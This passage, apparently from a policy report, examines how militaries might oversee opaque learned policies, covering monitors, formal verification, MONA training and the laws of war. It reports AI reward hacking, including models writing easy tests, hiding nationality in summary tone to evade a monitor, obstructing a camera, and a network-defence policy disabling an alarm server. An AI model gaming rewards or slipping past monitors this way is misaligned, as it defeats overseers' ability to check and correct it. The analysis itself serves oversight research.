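When the three independent systems agree, they are wrong about once in 700 cases, compared with about once in 17 for the systems with the shared flaw. But the flawed systems agree more often, so an army that judged its systems by how often they agreed would prefer the worse set. To detect the shared flaw, it would have to test the systems on problems with known answers and count how often they are wrong together. It could do this for decisions about infected servers, but hardly for decisions about brigade attacks.

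Buying systems from three companies doesn't make their errors independent. All three systems may train on the same unvalidated simulator or read the same intelligence database. Even in Go, several teams built superhuman programs separately, yet the ring trick that beat KataGo also worked on some of the others.

The comparison with gunnery is weakest when AI systems disagree. An artillery observer can see where a shell landed in relation to the target. When one AI recommends the marsh and another the road, people can see that the recommendations differ, but nobody has observed which is right. A third system may break the tie without providing that observation.

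It is also unclear when two plans match. Gunners can set a tolerance in metres, but two plans that both use the marsh may differ in the hour of attack, which could decide whether it succeeds. But there are so many possible plans that three systems are unlikely to choose the same bad one by chance. Agreement on an unusual route is therefore better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, provided the systems don't share a flaw.

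Requiring consensus would also hold back some of the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair hope to use. If each of three systems independently has a 50% chance of finding such a plan, all three will find it only one time in eight. In most of the other cases, the systems will disagree, and the plan will go to a person who can't tell whether it is brilliant.

### Limits that apply whatever the policy chooses

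An army can also let the policy choose actions but block the most dangerous ones. In *runtime assurance*, a simple monitor tracks the system while it operates and hands control to a trusted backup if the system gets too close to a forbidden state. *Shielding*, a similar method, checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup even if they can't verify the policy.

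Suppose the depot drone must never enter the airspace of a nearby civilian airfield. It flies at up to 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs up to 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks its position twice a second, the drone may travel another 10 metres between checks. The monitor should therefore brake the drone whenever it is heading towards the boundary and within 50 metres of it. This keeps the drone out even if no one can explain why the policy steered it there.

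The guarantee depends on the figures. If a strong tailwind halves the drone's braking, it needs 90 metres to stop and could end up 40 metres inside the airfield. An enemy who feeds the drone a false position could defeat the monitor completely.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper mainly about a training method, gives the example of an agent that manages a data centre's workload. Its engineers could define a safe range of settings and let it do anything within that range. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think this approach is sensible but works only in fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about a given result. The network-defence policy that shut down the alarm server shows the difficulty. A shield could forbid it to touch that server, but the policy might then reduce the alarms by raising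 the threshold that triggers them. The defenders would have to foresee and block every such workaround.

A monitor can enforce only rules that it can check from its own inputs. It can stop a weapon from firing outside a certain area or after a certain time. To enforce a rule against attacking civilians, it would first have to recognise them, which would probably require another opaque network.

A monitor also needs a safe alternative. The drone can brake or hover, but a warship facing a possible missile has no such option. For the brigade, a monitor might check that every route has enough fuel, but it couldn't determine whether the marsh is the better route.

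When an officer only partly understands a system, Wood and Rebera recommend restricting where and when it is used and adopting cautious decision rules. They add that people need some idea of what mistakes the system might make, and how serious those could be, to set such limits. They argue that an officer without that minimal understanding shouldn't deploy the system.

### What engineers have proved about collision avoidance

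Tests cover a limited number of situations, whereas *formal verification* uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Take a tiny invented network whose only input is the distance d, in kilometres, to another aircraft. It has two hidden nodes, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

h₁ = max(0, d − 4)

h₂ = max(0, 6 − d)

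output = 3h₁ − h₂

Suppose the output must stay above 5 whenever the other aircraft is between 7 and 10 kilometres away. Throughout that range 6 − d is negative, so h₂ is zero and the output is 3(d − 4), which runs from 9 to 18. This proves the property for every distance in the range, including those that nobody would have tested. If engineers extend the range down to 5 kilometres, h₂ may be zero or positive, so they have to check the two cases separately. They then find a counterexample at 5 kilometres, where the output is only 2.

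*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family for uncrewed aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes of the kind in the example, so checking every combination separately could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

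Their program, Reluplex, usually avoids most of this work. It looks for an input that would violate the property, and temporarily allows some nodes to have inconsistent values while it searches. It then corrects them one by one, and divides the problem into cases only when a node keeps needing correction. If the search rules out every possible violation, the property holds. The team tested ten properties, including these:

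| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, in specified conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
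| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The two kinds of failure had different causes. The last property exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But they decided that the 35 networks that failed the second property were behaving acceptably. Those networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had proposed a property they didn't need, and a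 proof can likewise confirm a property that they should not have wanted.

Katz and colleagues could also prove that small changes to an input, like those an enemy or a faulty sensor might cause, would not alter the advice. At one of the five points they tested, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs altered the advice, but at least one change of up to 0.05 did. They could prove this robustness across the whole range of inputs only for small networks. They used approximate arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee that every result is correct.

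Aircraft may collide even if each piece of advice is correct, because each turn changes the situation in which the system gives its next advice. *Closed-loop* verification checks the networks and the aircraft together throughout an encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) used this method to reach the conclusion in its title. Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof was also closed-loop, but it covered different networks. A buyer therefore needs to ask which network a proof covers, and whether it concerns individual advice or the outcome of the encounter.

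Verification could probably help with some other small policies. The racing drone Swift has only 256 hidden nodes, but its 31 inputs would make the search harder than for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which developers commonly use for images. Images raise a further problem because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a civilian, while "approaching from the left" is easy to express as a range of angles. For the marsh plan, there is no agreed property to prove.

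### What ACAS X certification shows

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems is still a useful precedent for acting without a stated reason. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry an older system, TCAS. For ACAS X, engineers specified the problem mathematically and had a computer calculate advice that reduces the risk of collision while avoiding unnecessary alerts. Nobody wrote a separate justification for each piece of advice, such as turning right at one angle and left at another.

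Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system completed that many representative encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about two in a million. This evidence measures outcomes, so it can justify following the system's advice even if the pilot never learns the reason for it. But Katz and colleagues consider it insufficient for the networks, whose inputs vary continuously, because a fault could lie between the tested points.

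The precedent doesn't show that regulators would accept any well-tested opaque policy. Engineers can recalculate an entry in the table from the model and the penalties they specified, and they understand the physics of two aircraft well. The system can recommend only a few manoeuvres, and the other pilot is normally trying to avoid a collision too, which is cooperation that a warship or a brigade can't count on.

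### Operators as handlers

Proofs and monitors require somebody to state in advance what the policy must not do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, by Wood, relies instead on people who know the system well enough to sense when something is wrong. Wood wants soldiers to treat an opaque system as a handler treats a combat assault dog. The handler can't explain everything the dog does but learns when it is likely to misbehave, decides when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for what it then does. Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

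He makes recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Handlers should be present while developers train the system, study the data and mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they should have the authority to halt an attack. Afterwards, they should help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. An army that buys a finished system would miss the first stage, much as someone who buys a trained dog can't expect it to obey immediately.

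In his earlier paper, Wood observes that armed forces have long used autonomous weapons such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Soldiers can use these responsibly if they know when the weapons will and won't work, even if they don't know the engineering reasons. But those weapons follow fairly clear targeting rules, so experience in one place is a good guide to their behaviour elsewhere. A learned policy, by contrast, may behave well for months and then fail because of a detail its handler never noticed.

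Wood concedes that dogs and AI differ. A dog's mistake often has a particular cause, such as fear, but an AI's mistake may reveal a fault in the whole system. A network can also spread that mistake to many weapons at once. Enemies can poison an AI's training data or confuse it electronically. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though robots are sent so that people don't have to take such risks.

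A more serious difference is that dogs show signs of distress that people have learned to recognise, while a policy may show none. KataGo gave almost no warning before the ring attack beat it, and its regular users had never noticed the weakness. Wood's advice that handlers should try to break the system is useful, but handlers would probably need help from trained attackers.

Handlers also need frequent feedback to develop good intuitions. Someone who supervises a patrol drone may watch hundreds of flights and learn how it behaves in wind, but a commander gets little such feedback on a planning system. Wood notes that familiarity doesn't automatically make people better at predicting behaviour, and that they also need some technical knowledge. He presents the approach as a sketch and calls for empirical research on real teams. Making handlers responsible gives them a strong motive to be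 careful, but no extra information about what the policy will do.

### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera give practical judgment a similar role, but they first ask whether to use the system at all. By default, they would leave an opaque system off unless it clearly improves matters. They argue that experienced people notice morally important details that no rule lists. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a human sees that he is bathing and questions whether to shoot him.

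They also treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and stress use up. In their example, a commander is managing her defences as enemy forces mobilise. She can cope now, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If she can't pass the extra work to other people or to predictable software, she may let an opaque system take over limited tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, while she keeps the decisions that most need her attention.

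Wood and Rebera imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0. If the commander has delegated tasks, the meter should be close to 0 by the end of the mission, because anything left over means she delegated unnecessarily. They intend this partly to stop people from losing skills by relying too much on machines. But it leaves her with no reserve if the enemy attacks just as the mission ends, so an army would be wiser to accept some unnecessary delegation.

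Wood and Rebera's approach also depends on tired people recognising how tired they are. They answer that superiors should take the decision away from officers who lack the necessary judgment, as they already do with subordinates in distress. In their example, though, the commander's superiors are equally overloaded. It would be safer for her to decide before the battle which tasks to hand over, and within what limits.

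Researchers have rarely tested this kind of judgment against opaque policies. In the bail study, most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have. Wood and Rebera don't claim that judgment is enough by itself. They compare safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice should cover the holes in another. If the handler, the monitor and the second AI all rely on the same faulty radar, its errors can get past all three.

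### Rewarding only steps that people can judge in advance

Developers could avoid some of these problems by changing what the policy learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for whatever later success it leads to, even if nobody understands the connection. The method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes that link. The policy learns to maximise

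r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for an action and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

At the depot, ordinary training credits the flight to the ridge with the reward from the scan that follows. Under MONA, the policy would receive only the −1 for battery use and whatever approval the overseer gives. An overseer who understands the value of the overlook might add 9, for a total of 8, and the drone would still choose the ridge. An overseer who sees no point in flying there would add nothing, and the drone would choose the road, which is worth 4. If the overlook is a good place to scan from, the drone loses 4 points by taking the road. But if the overlook scored well only because of a mistake in the simulator, withholding approval has prevented the policy from learning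 that mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three invented tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it scored well with poor programs. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

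In the second task, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve it. The researchers had constructed the data so that using nationality would improve the score. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. It wrote favourably about a Welsh teacher whose income was barely above her expenses, but treated the same figures as a concern when the researchers changed her nationality to English. A monitor that penalised references to nationality didn't prevent this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

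The third task was a grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game when a block went in. Ordinary training with a long enough planning horizon taught the agent to obstruct the camera with one block so that it could score with both. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single block, as intended.

MONA stopped working in the loan task when the researchers based approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of a model completed the decision, and its result became the approval score. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and the decisions depended on nationality again. An army would be similarly tempted to approve each step of a plan by running the rest of it in a wargame. Farquhar and colleagues say that simulating the policy's own later actions loses most of MONA's benefits, although it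 prevents the policy from exploiting real-world features that the simulator lacks.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for people to judge. "Turn left at the bridge" may be small enough, but "capture the town" probably isn't. The overseer can also be wrong, and training still rewards the policy for making a bad step look good.

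MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. Farquhar and colleagues say move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA because the move's value surprised people. They still think the method could exceed human ability, since people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have found. Performance falls much further with a poor overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid task with approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. The best version showed no cheating, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, far less than with perfect approval. The paper suggests that the noisy approval may have suppressed good behaviour along with bad.

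A planning policy trained successfully with MONA would be unlikely to recommend the marsh unless its overseers could see some merit in the idea beforehand. The army would avoid many bad plans that nobody understands, but would also lose the good ones that Simpson and Hill and Blair want commanders to follow. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for most current systems, because they think people can still detect and correct most cheating before it does catastrophic harm. They make an exception where even rare hidden failures are intolerable and the available monitors might miss them, which could well be true of a system that sends a brigade into battle.

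## What the law requires a decision-maker to know

A commander may conclude from tests, proofs and monitors that she can rely on a policy, but she also needs to know whether she may lawfully act on a choice that nobody can explain. No treaty forbids opaque software in war, but the law of armed conflict requires her to know certain things about a target and the likely effects of attacking it. An unexplained recommendation may not include that information. Police and border officers must often meet a stricter standard, because the people they stop can ask for reasons and go to court.

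### The rules on attacks

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined it, but many of its rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally required. None of the articles below mentions explanations, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Rule | What it requires | Reasons, reliable results or both |
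|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51) | Attack only military targets, with weapons that people can direct at them | Results for the weapon, reasons for many attacks on people |
| Presumption of civilian status (Article 50(1)) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Reasons to believe that this person is a lawful target |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Both |
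| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and keep civilian harm to a minimum | Both, as far as time allows |
| Weapon review (Article 36) | Determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances | Mainly results |

"Reasons" here means facts that would justify the attack. These facts may be available even when nobody can follow the network's calculations, just as an officer can check a scout's report without knowing why the scout looked in that direction.

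Courts can judge a weapon by its results. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) notes that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal considered the M-87 Orkan rocket indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The judges needed to know how widely the rockets scattered, but not why each one landed where it did. By that standard, a ship's policy for assigning interceptors can be lawful even if it is opaque, provided it reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners. Kwik and Van Engers also expect operators to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour with high accuracy, and they hold that more than a remote possibility of unforeseeable behaviour makes a weapon unlawful. The Go program KataGo would fail that test, because it lost to a trick that its users had missed for years.

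Good test results are weaker evidence of whether a particular person is a lawful target. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, accepts in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that AI may generally distinguish lawful targets more accurately than people do. He is thinking mainly of members of the enemy's forces, whom an army may attack because of their status. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and no treaty defines exactly what that means. An American naval handbook tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly do this if she doesn't know the facts behind the software's output.

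His argument is strong when a man's entry on an attack list is only a name and a score. It is weaker if the entry includes video of the man carrying mortar rounds to a firing position that evening. The commander can then judge for herself whether the man is taking part in the fighting, even if nobody can explain how the network weighed the video.

A program's accuracy rate can't remove doubt about whether a particular person is a civilian. Suppose 100 fighters live among 9,900 civilians, and a program correctly classifies 99% of each group. It flags 99 fighters and 99 civilians, so a flagged person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. A commander who attacked someone only because the program had flagged him would violate the presumption of civilian status.

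The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain joined, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect her troops. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. In its 2003 judgment against the general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslav tribunal asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information he had, that his target was a combatant. A policy's output can contribute to such a belief, but only if the commander knows how often that output is right about people in this man's situation.

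Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to reconcile with an unexplained action. Software may estimate civilian harm well, but the commander must weigh that harm against a military advantage that depends on the wider campaign. Sullivan notes that Canada requires an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will contribute to the operation, and that Germany thinks "no abstract calculations" of the advantage are possible. He worries that commanders won't know how an opaque system has balanced harm against advantage.

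A policy trained by reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because it may favour an attack for an effect that comes much later. Suppose the brigade's planning policy recommends shelling a footbridge, and the shelling would probably kill two people in the house beside it. Nobody on the staff can see what the attack would achieve. The policy may have learned that losing the bridge makes the enemy move a gun that would otherwise cover the marsh, or it may be exploiting a mistake in the simulator. Under Article 52, the bridge is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol adds that "concrete and direct" excludes advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term.

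A commander can't weigh two deaths against a military advantage she can't identify, however often the policy wins in exercises. If her staff work out that the gun will probably move, she has a justification she can assess, and how the network reached its recommendation matters much less. She legally needs a justification, and explaining the network would be only one way to find it.

These rules protect civilians, and to some extent enemy soldiers, but not the soldiers she sends through the marsh. Her duties to them come from national law and military regulations. A plan that is reckless with her own brigade can therefore comply with the law of armed conflict.

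The rule on precautions also includes a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Sullivan argues that a commander can't easily verify a target without knowing what information led the software to select it and how the software weighed that information. But she can often get the information she needs about the target independently, for example by sending a drone to look. Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. They say that a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in her situation, and that knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs would probably be enough. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers report that a main cause was poor attention to finding weaknesses during design, which meant that nobody could warn the crews about them.

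Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A brigade staff can spend the night checking the footbridge, while a ship's captain with a missile twenty seconds away must have taken most of his precautions before the alarm, such as loading civilian air routes into the system. The rule can also favour an opaque policy, because attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If realistic tests show that the opaque policy hits fewer bystanders than the alternative, a commander who has both needs a good reason to use the alternative.

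### Approving a weapon that nobody fully understands

Commanders rarely have the time or training to investigate a network, so much depends on the review a state carries out before it issues a weapon. Kwik and Van Engers note that reviewers may approve a weapon conditionally, with instructions about when and how to use it. They don't expect perfect accuracy, since no weapon has ever achieved it. But opacity makes it harder for testers to guarantee that performance will hold up in the field. No treaty sets an acceptable reliability figure, and Kwik and Van Engers urge states to consider what it should be when nobody can rule out a rare, unexpected failure.

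William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in his article for the Lieber Institute whether passing tests is enough if the system may be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons". The agent trained on the video game CoinRun did that when it collected coins by always running right. Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set a required level for each use, depending on the system's function and the harm a failure could do. Reviewers would then measure each system against that level. Boothby doesn't conclude that a system must be explainable to be lawful.

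On a scale from zero to ten, Boothby thinks most uses of force would need a high or very high score, while a decision to go to war or use a nuclear weapon might need a ten. Testing couldn't establish a ten, because even a long run of trials without a failure can't show that the failure rate is zero, and no one can test a policy on real nuclear crises. If states adopted his requirement, they could not in practice leave such a decision to an unexplained policy.

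Boothby considers the objection that people make mistakes too. He answers that people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, but may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI system. This overstates the difference. Investigators can rerun a policy on the inputs it received and change them one at a time, which they can't do with a tired officer. They need the recorded inputs and the exact version of the network to do this, so a state that wants to meet Boothby's concern should refuse to approve a weapon that doesn't keep both.

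He also wants testers to have a complete list of everything that could make a system perform badly, including enemy hacking, bias and deception by the AI. They should also check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. A complete list is probably unattainable, since KataGo's developers, for example, couldn't have listed the ring attack before anyone knew about it.

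Boothby believes commanders may assume that equipment issued by the state is lawful to use within the limits set out in the accompanying documents. He applies this to decision-support systems as well as weapons, although lawyers disagree on whether planning software counts as a weapon or "method of warfare" that Article 36 requires a state to review. Under this assumption, the commander doesn't have to audit the network, but she must still make the decision about each attack, because an approved weapon can still hit the wrong house. The assumption also holds only within the limits of the approval, so if reviewers approved the planning policy for open country, she would need new legal advice before using it in a town.

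Boothby expects states fighting for survival to pursue autonomous weapons even if some lawyers interpret existing law as forbidding those whose decisions are unexplained. That prediction may well be accurate, but a state's wish to use a weapon doesn't make the weapon lawful.

### Finding out what happened afterwards

States must also investigate possible violations, stop them from happening again and prosecute the most serious. Kwik and Van Engers argue that an opaque system hinders all three. If a drone attacks a bus and nobody knows why, the army can't tell whether to repair one damaged sensor or withdraw every drone that runs the same network. Some weapons also destroy themselves when they hit their targets, along with any evidence they haven't already transmitted.

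In criminal trials, prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, knowing that a result would occur "in the ordinary course of events" is generally enough. A commander might therefore escape conviction because they had no idea how a policy would behave.

Kwik and Van Engers compare this with the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader who used software to manipulate markets by placing orders he meant to cancel. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2017 relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs designed to do this. One legal scholar they cite doubts that he could have been convicted if he had asked only for a program that maximised profit and the program had discovered the fraudulent method itself. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also finds its own methods. Kwik and Van Engers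 warn that opacity could therefore protect people by keeping them ignorant.

It doesn't protect the state to the same extent. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations even if no individual intended them. Whether anyone deserves moral blame is a separate question.

### How much performance to give up for an explanation

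Kwik and Van Engers find no explicit ban on opaque AI in the law of armed conflict, but they conclude that a state arguably can't meet all its obligations while using a *fully* opaque weapon. They treat opacity as a matter of degree. Even if no one can interpret a network's weights, tests may make its behavior predictable, and its developers may know which inputs affect its choices. This brings their view closer to Sullivan's. He objects to commanders acting on outputs they can't assess, while Kwik and Van Engers think engineers and reviewers can do much of that assessment in advance and pass on the results.

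A less reliable weapon makes more errors, but a less explainable one makes it harder to hold its users legally accountable (Asser Institute, 2024). *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) argues that the law sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both minimums, performance takes priority.

Suppose a navy has to choose among four policies for intercepting missiles that are all equally safe for civilian aircraft. It requires a success rate of at least 92%, and engineers must be able to find out which inputs led to a failure.

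| Policy | Success rate in tests | What engineers can find out after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Nothing |
| B | 97% | Which inputs changed the choice |
| C | 94% | Every step of the choice |
| D | 90% | Every step of the choice |

Under the guideline, the navy would rule out A and D, then choose B over C because B intercepts more missiles. It would accept a loss of two percentage points in performance to use B instead of A, but not a further loss of three points to use C instead of B.

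The result depends on where the navy sets the minimums. If it required no explanation at all, it would choose A, and the guideline sets no minimum that would prevent this. The performance figure also has to include harm to civilians, or the navy could choose a policy that intercepts everything, including airliners. The navy has to choose between B and C only if the supplier has looked for a readable policy that succeeds as often as B and found none.

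### What military policies promise

Governments have also made commitments that go beyond the treaties in places, though most are too general to settle whether a particular policy is acceptable. The dates in the table matter because governments can revise these commitments much more easily than a treaty.

| Text | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department's AI principles (2020) | Relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods should be open to audit | Internal policy |
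| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 version) | Realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding within the department |
| NATO's AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | Explainability and traceability are among its principles | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Methods, data, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and auditable | Not legally binding |

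The American texts require people to understand a system well enough to use it, but they do not require a reason for each action. An operator could know how to switch an autonomous weapon on and off, and when it tends to fail, even if no one could explain why it chose one tank over another.

In its original strategy, NATO called for systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan reports that the 2024 revision kept the principles but set no goals for achieving explainability, and that the US-led Political Declaration doesn't mention explainability. He objects that the declaration covers the materials that go into a model but not the model itself. The racing drone Swift illustrates his point, since outsiders can audit a good deal from its published training details, but those details don't explain its turns.

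Sullivan thinks governments lost interest in explainability partly because ChatGPT and similar products encouraged them to develop first and explain later. He also blames the belief that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain. He predicts that adopting systems nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe". His legal arguments show that commanders may fail to do what the law requires of them, which is serious but doesn't establish that catastrophe is inevitable.

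### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have argued about the word "explainable" in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The talks cover weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention, which would include an automatic missile interceptor but not software that only proposes a route through a marsh.

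The experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people couldn't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. States were also to make sure, through testing and training, that people understood what the weapon could and couldn't do, but the draft didn't mention explainability. Any change that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets would have required a check that the weapon still complied with the law. Such checks would be demanding for learned policies, which developers may retrain often.

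Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records requests from some participants to restore earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wanted explainability included, arguing that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without it.

By July 2026 a new draft contained all four terms, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported them in August. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents these requirements, and the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate, as ways to implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

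The ICRC doesn't think explainability is enough. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An explanation might correctly show that the weapon selected the bus because soldiers had been on it, but the strike would still have killed the passengers. Under the ICRC's proposals, a navy could still use an autonomous missile interceptor, but nobody could use an autonomous weapon against the man on the attack list, even if its makers could explain its choices clearly.

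When the experts met at the end of August, they disagreed about what "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" meant and how strict the terms should be. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record Britain's view that these are common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. Britain wanted a system's behaviour to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Australia asked for "adequately" or a similar qualifier, so that a weapon would have to be explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful. Such a qualifier is sensible because a ship's captain and an accident investigator need different explanations, but it leaves each state to decide what is adequate for its own weapons.

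On 3 September the chair circulated another revision. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations didn't accept the disputed terms as agreed legal language, and said he had clarified what the terms required. He had also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon to a requirement that they *can* understand it, on the grounds that understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

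The experts adopted their report the next day. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later presented the report and described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His summary does not show whether the word "explainable" stayed in the text. A well-tested opaque policy could meet the requirement as he described it, because people can learn what a weapon will do without learning why. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations.

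According to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026), the member states responded to the report on 21 November by agreeing to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. They used that word because some countries had rejected "negotiation". Experts are to report in 2028. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The existing law of armed conflict continues to apply until something replaces it. A December 2025 resolution of the UN General Assembly repeats that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with that law, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether an opaque weapon can comply.

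### Police, borders and intelligence agencies

A person under arrest can usually demand reasons more easily than a person under military attack. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, requires officers to tell people promptly why they have been arrested, and entitles people to an effective remedy if the authorities violate their rights. A network's score is a poor explanation of why the police arrested a particular person, and someone given only that score may not know what to challenge in court.

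The main European judgment on this is case C-817/19, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2022. It concerns a 2016 EU directive under which airlines send passenger data to national authorities. The authorities compare the data with databases and with criteria set in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. The court upheld the directive but restricted how authorities may use it.

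The court held that authorities can't use self-learning systems that change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. Criteria that the software changes on its own are no longer set in advance. The directive also requires a person to review every match that the software produces, and the court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. The court observed that opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. The reviewer would then have little basis for checking the match, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy, especially if he wanted to show that the program had discriminated against him.

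During the administrative stage, officials may keep the criteria secret from the passenger, but he must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If he does go, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The passenger must be able to examine the same material, unless this would threaten state security.

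The ruling's scope is uncertain. It explicitly bans software that changes its own criteria, so a policy whose weights are fixed after training, as many are, might fall outside the ban. But its matches would be just as hard to explain, so the court's concerns about review and remedies would apply equally. The case also concerned profiling tools, which classify people, not reinforcement learning. The closest reinforcement learning equivalent is a policy that chooses travellers to search and keeps learning from what each search finds. The ruling offers little guidance on a policy that sends a patrol drone to the ridge.

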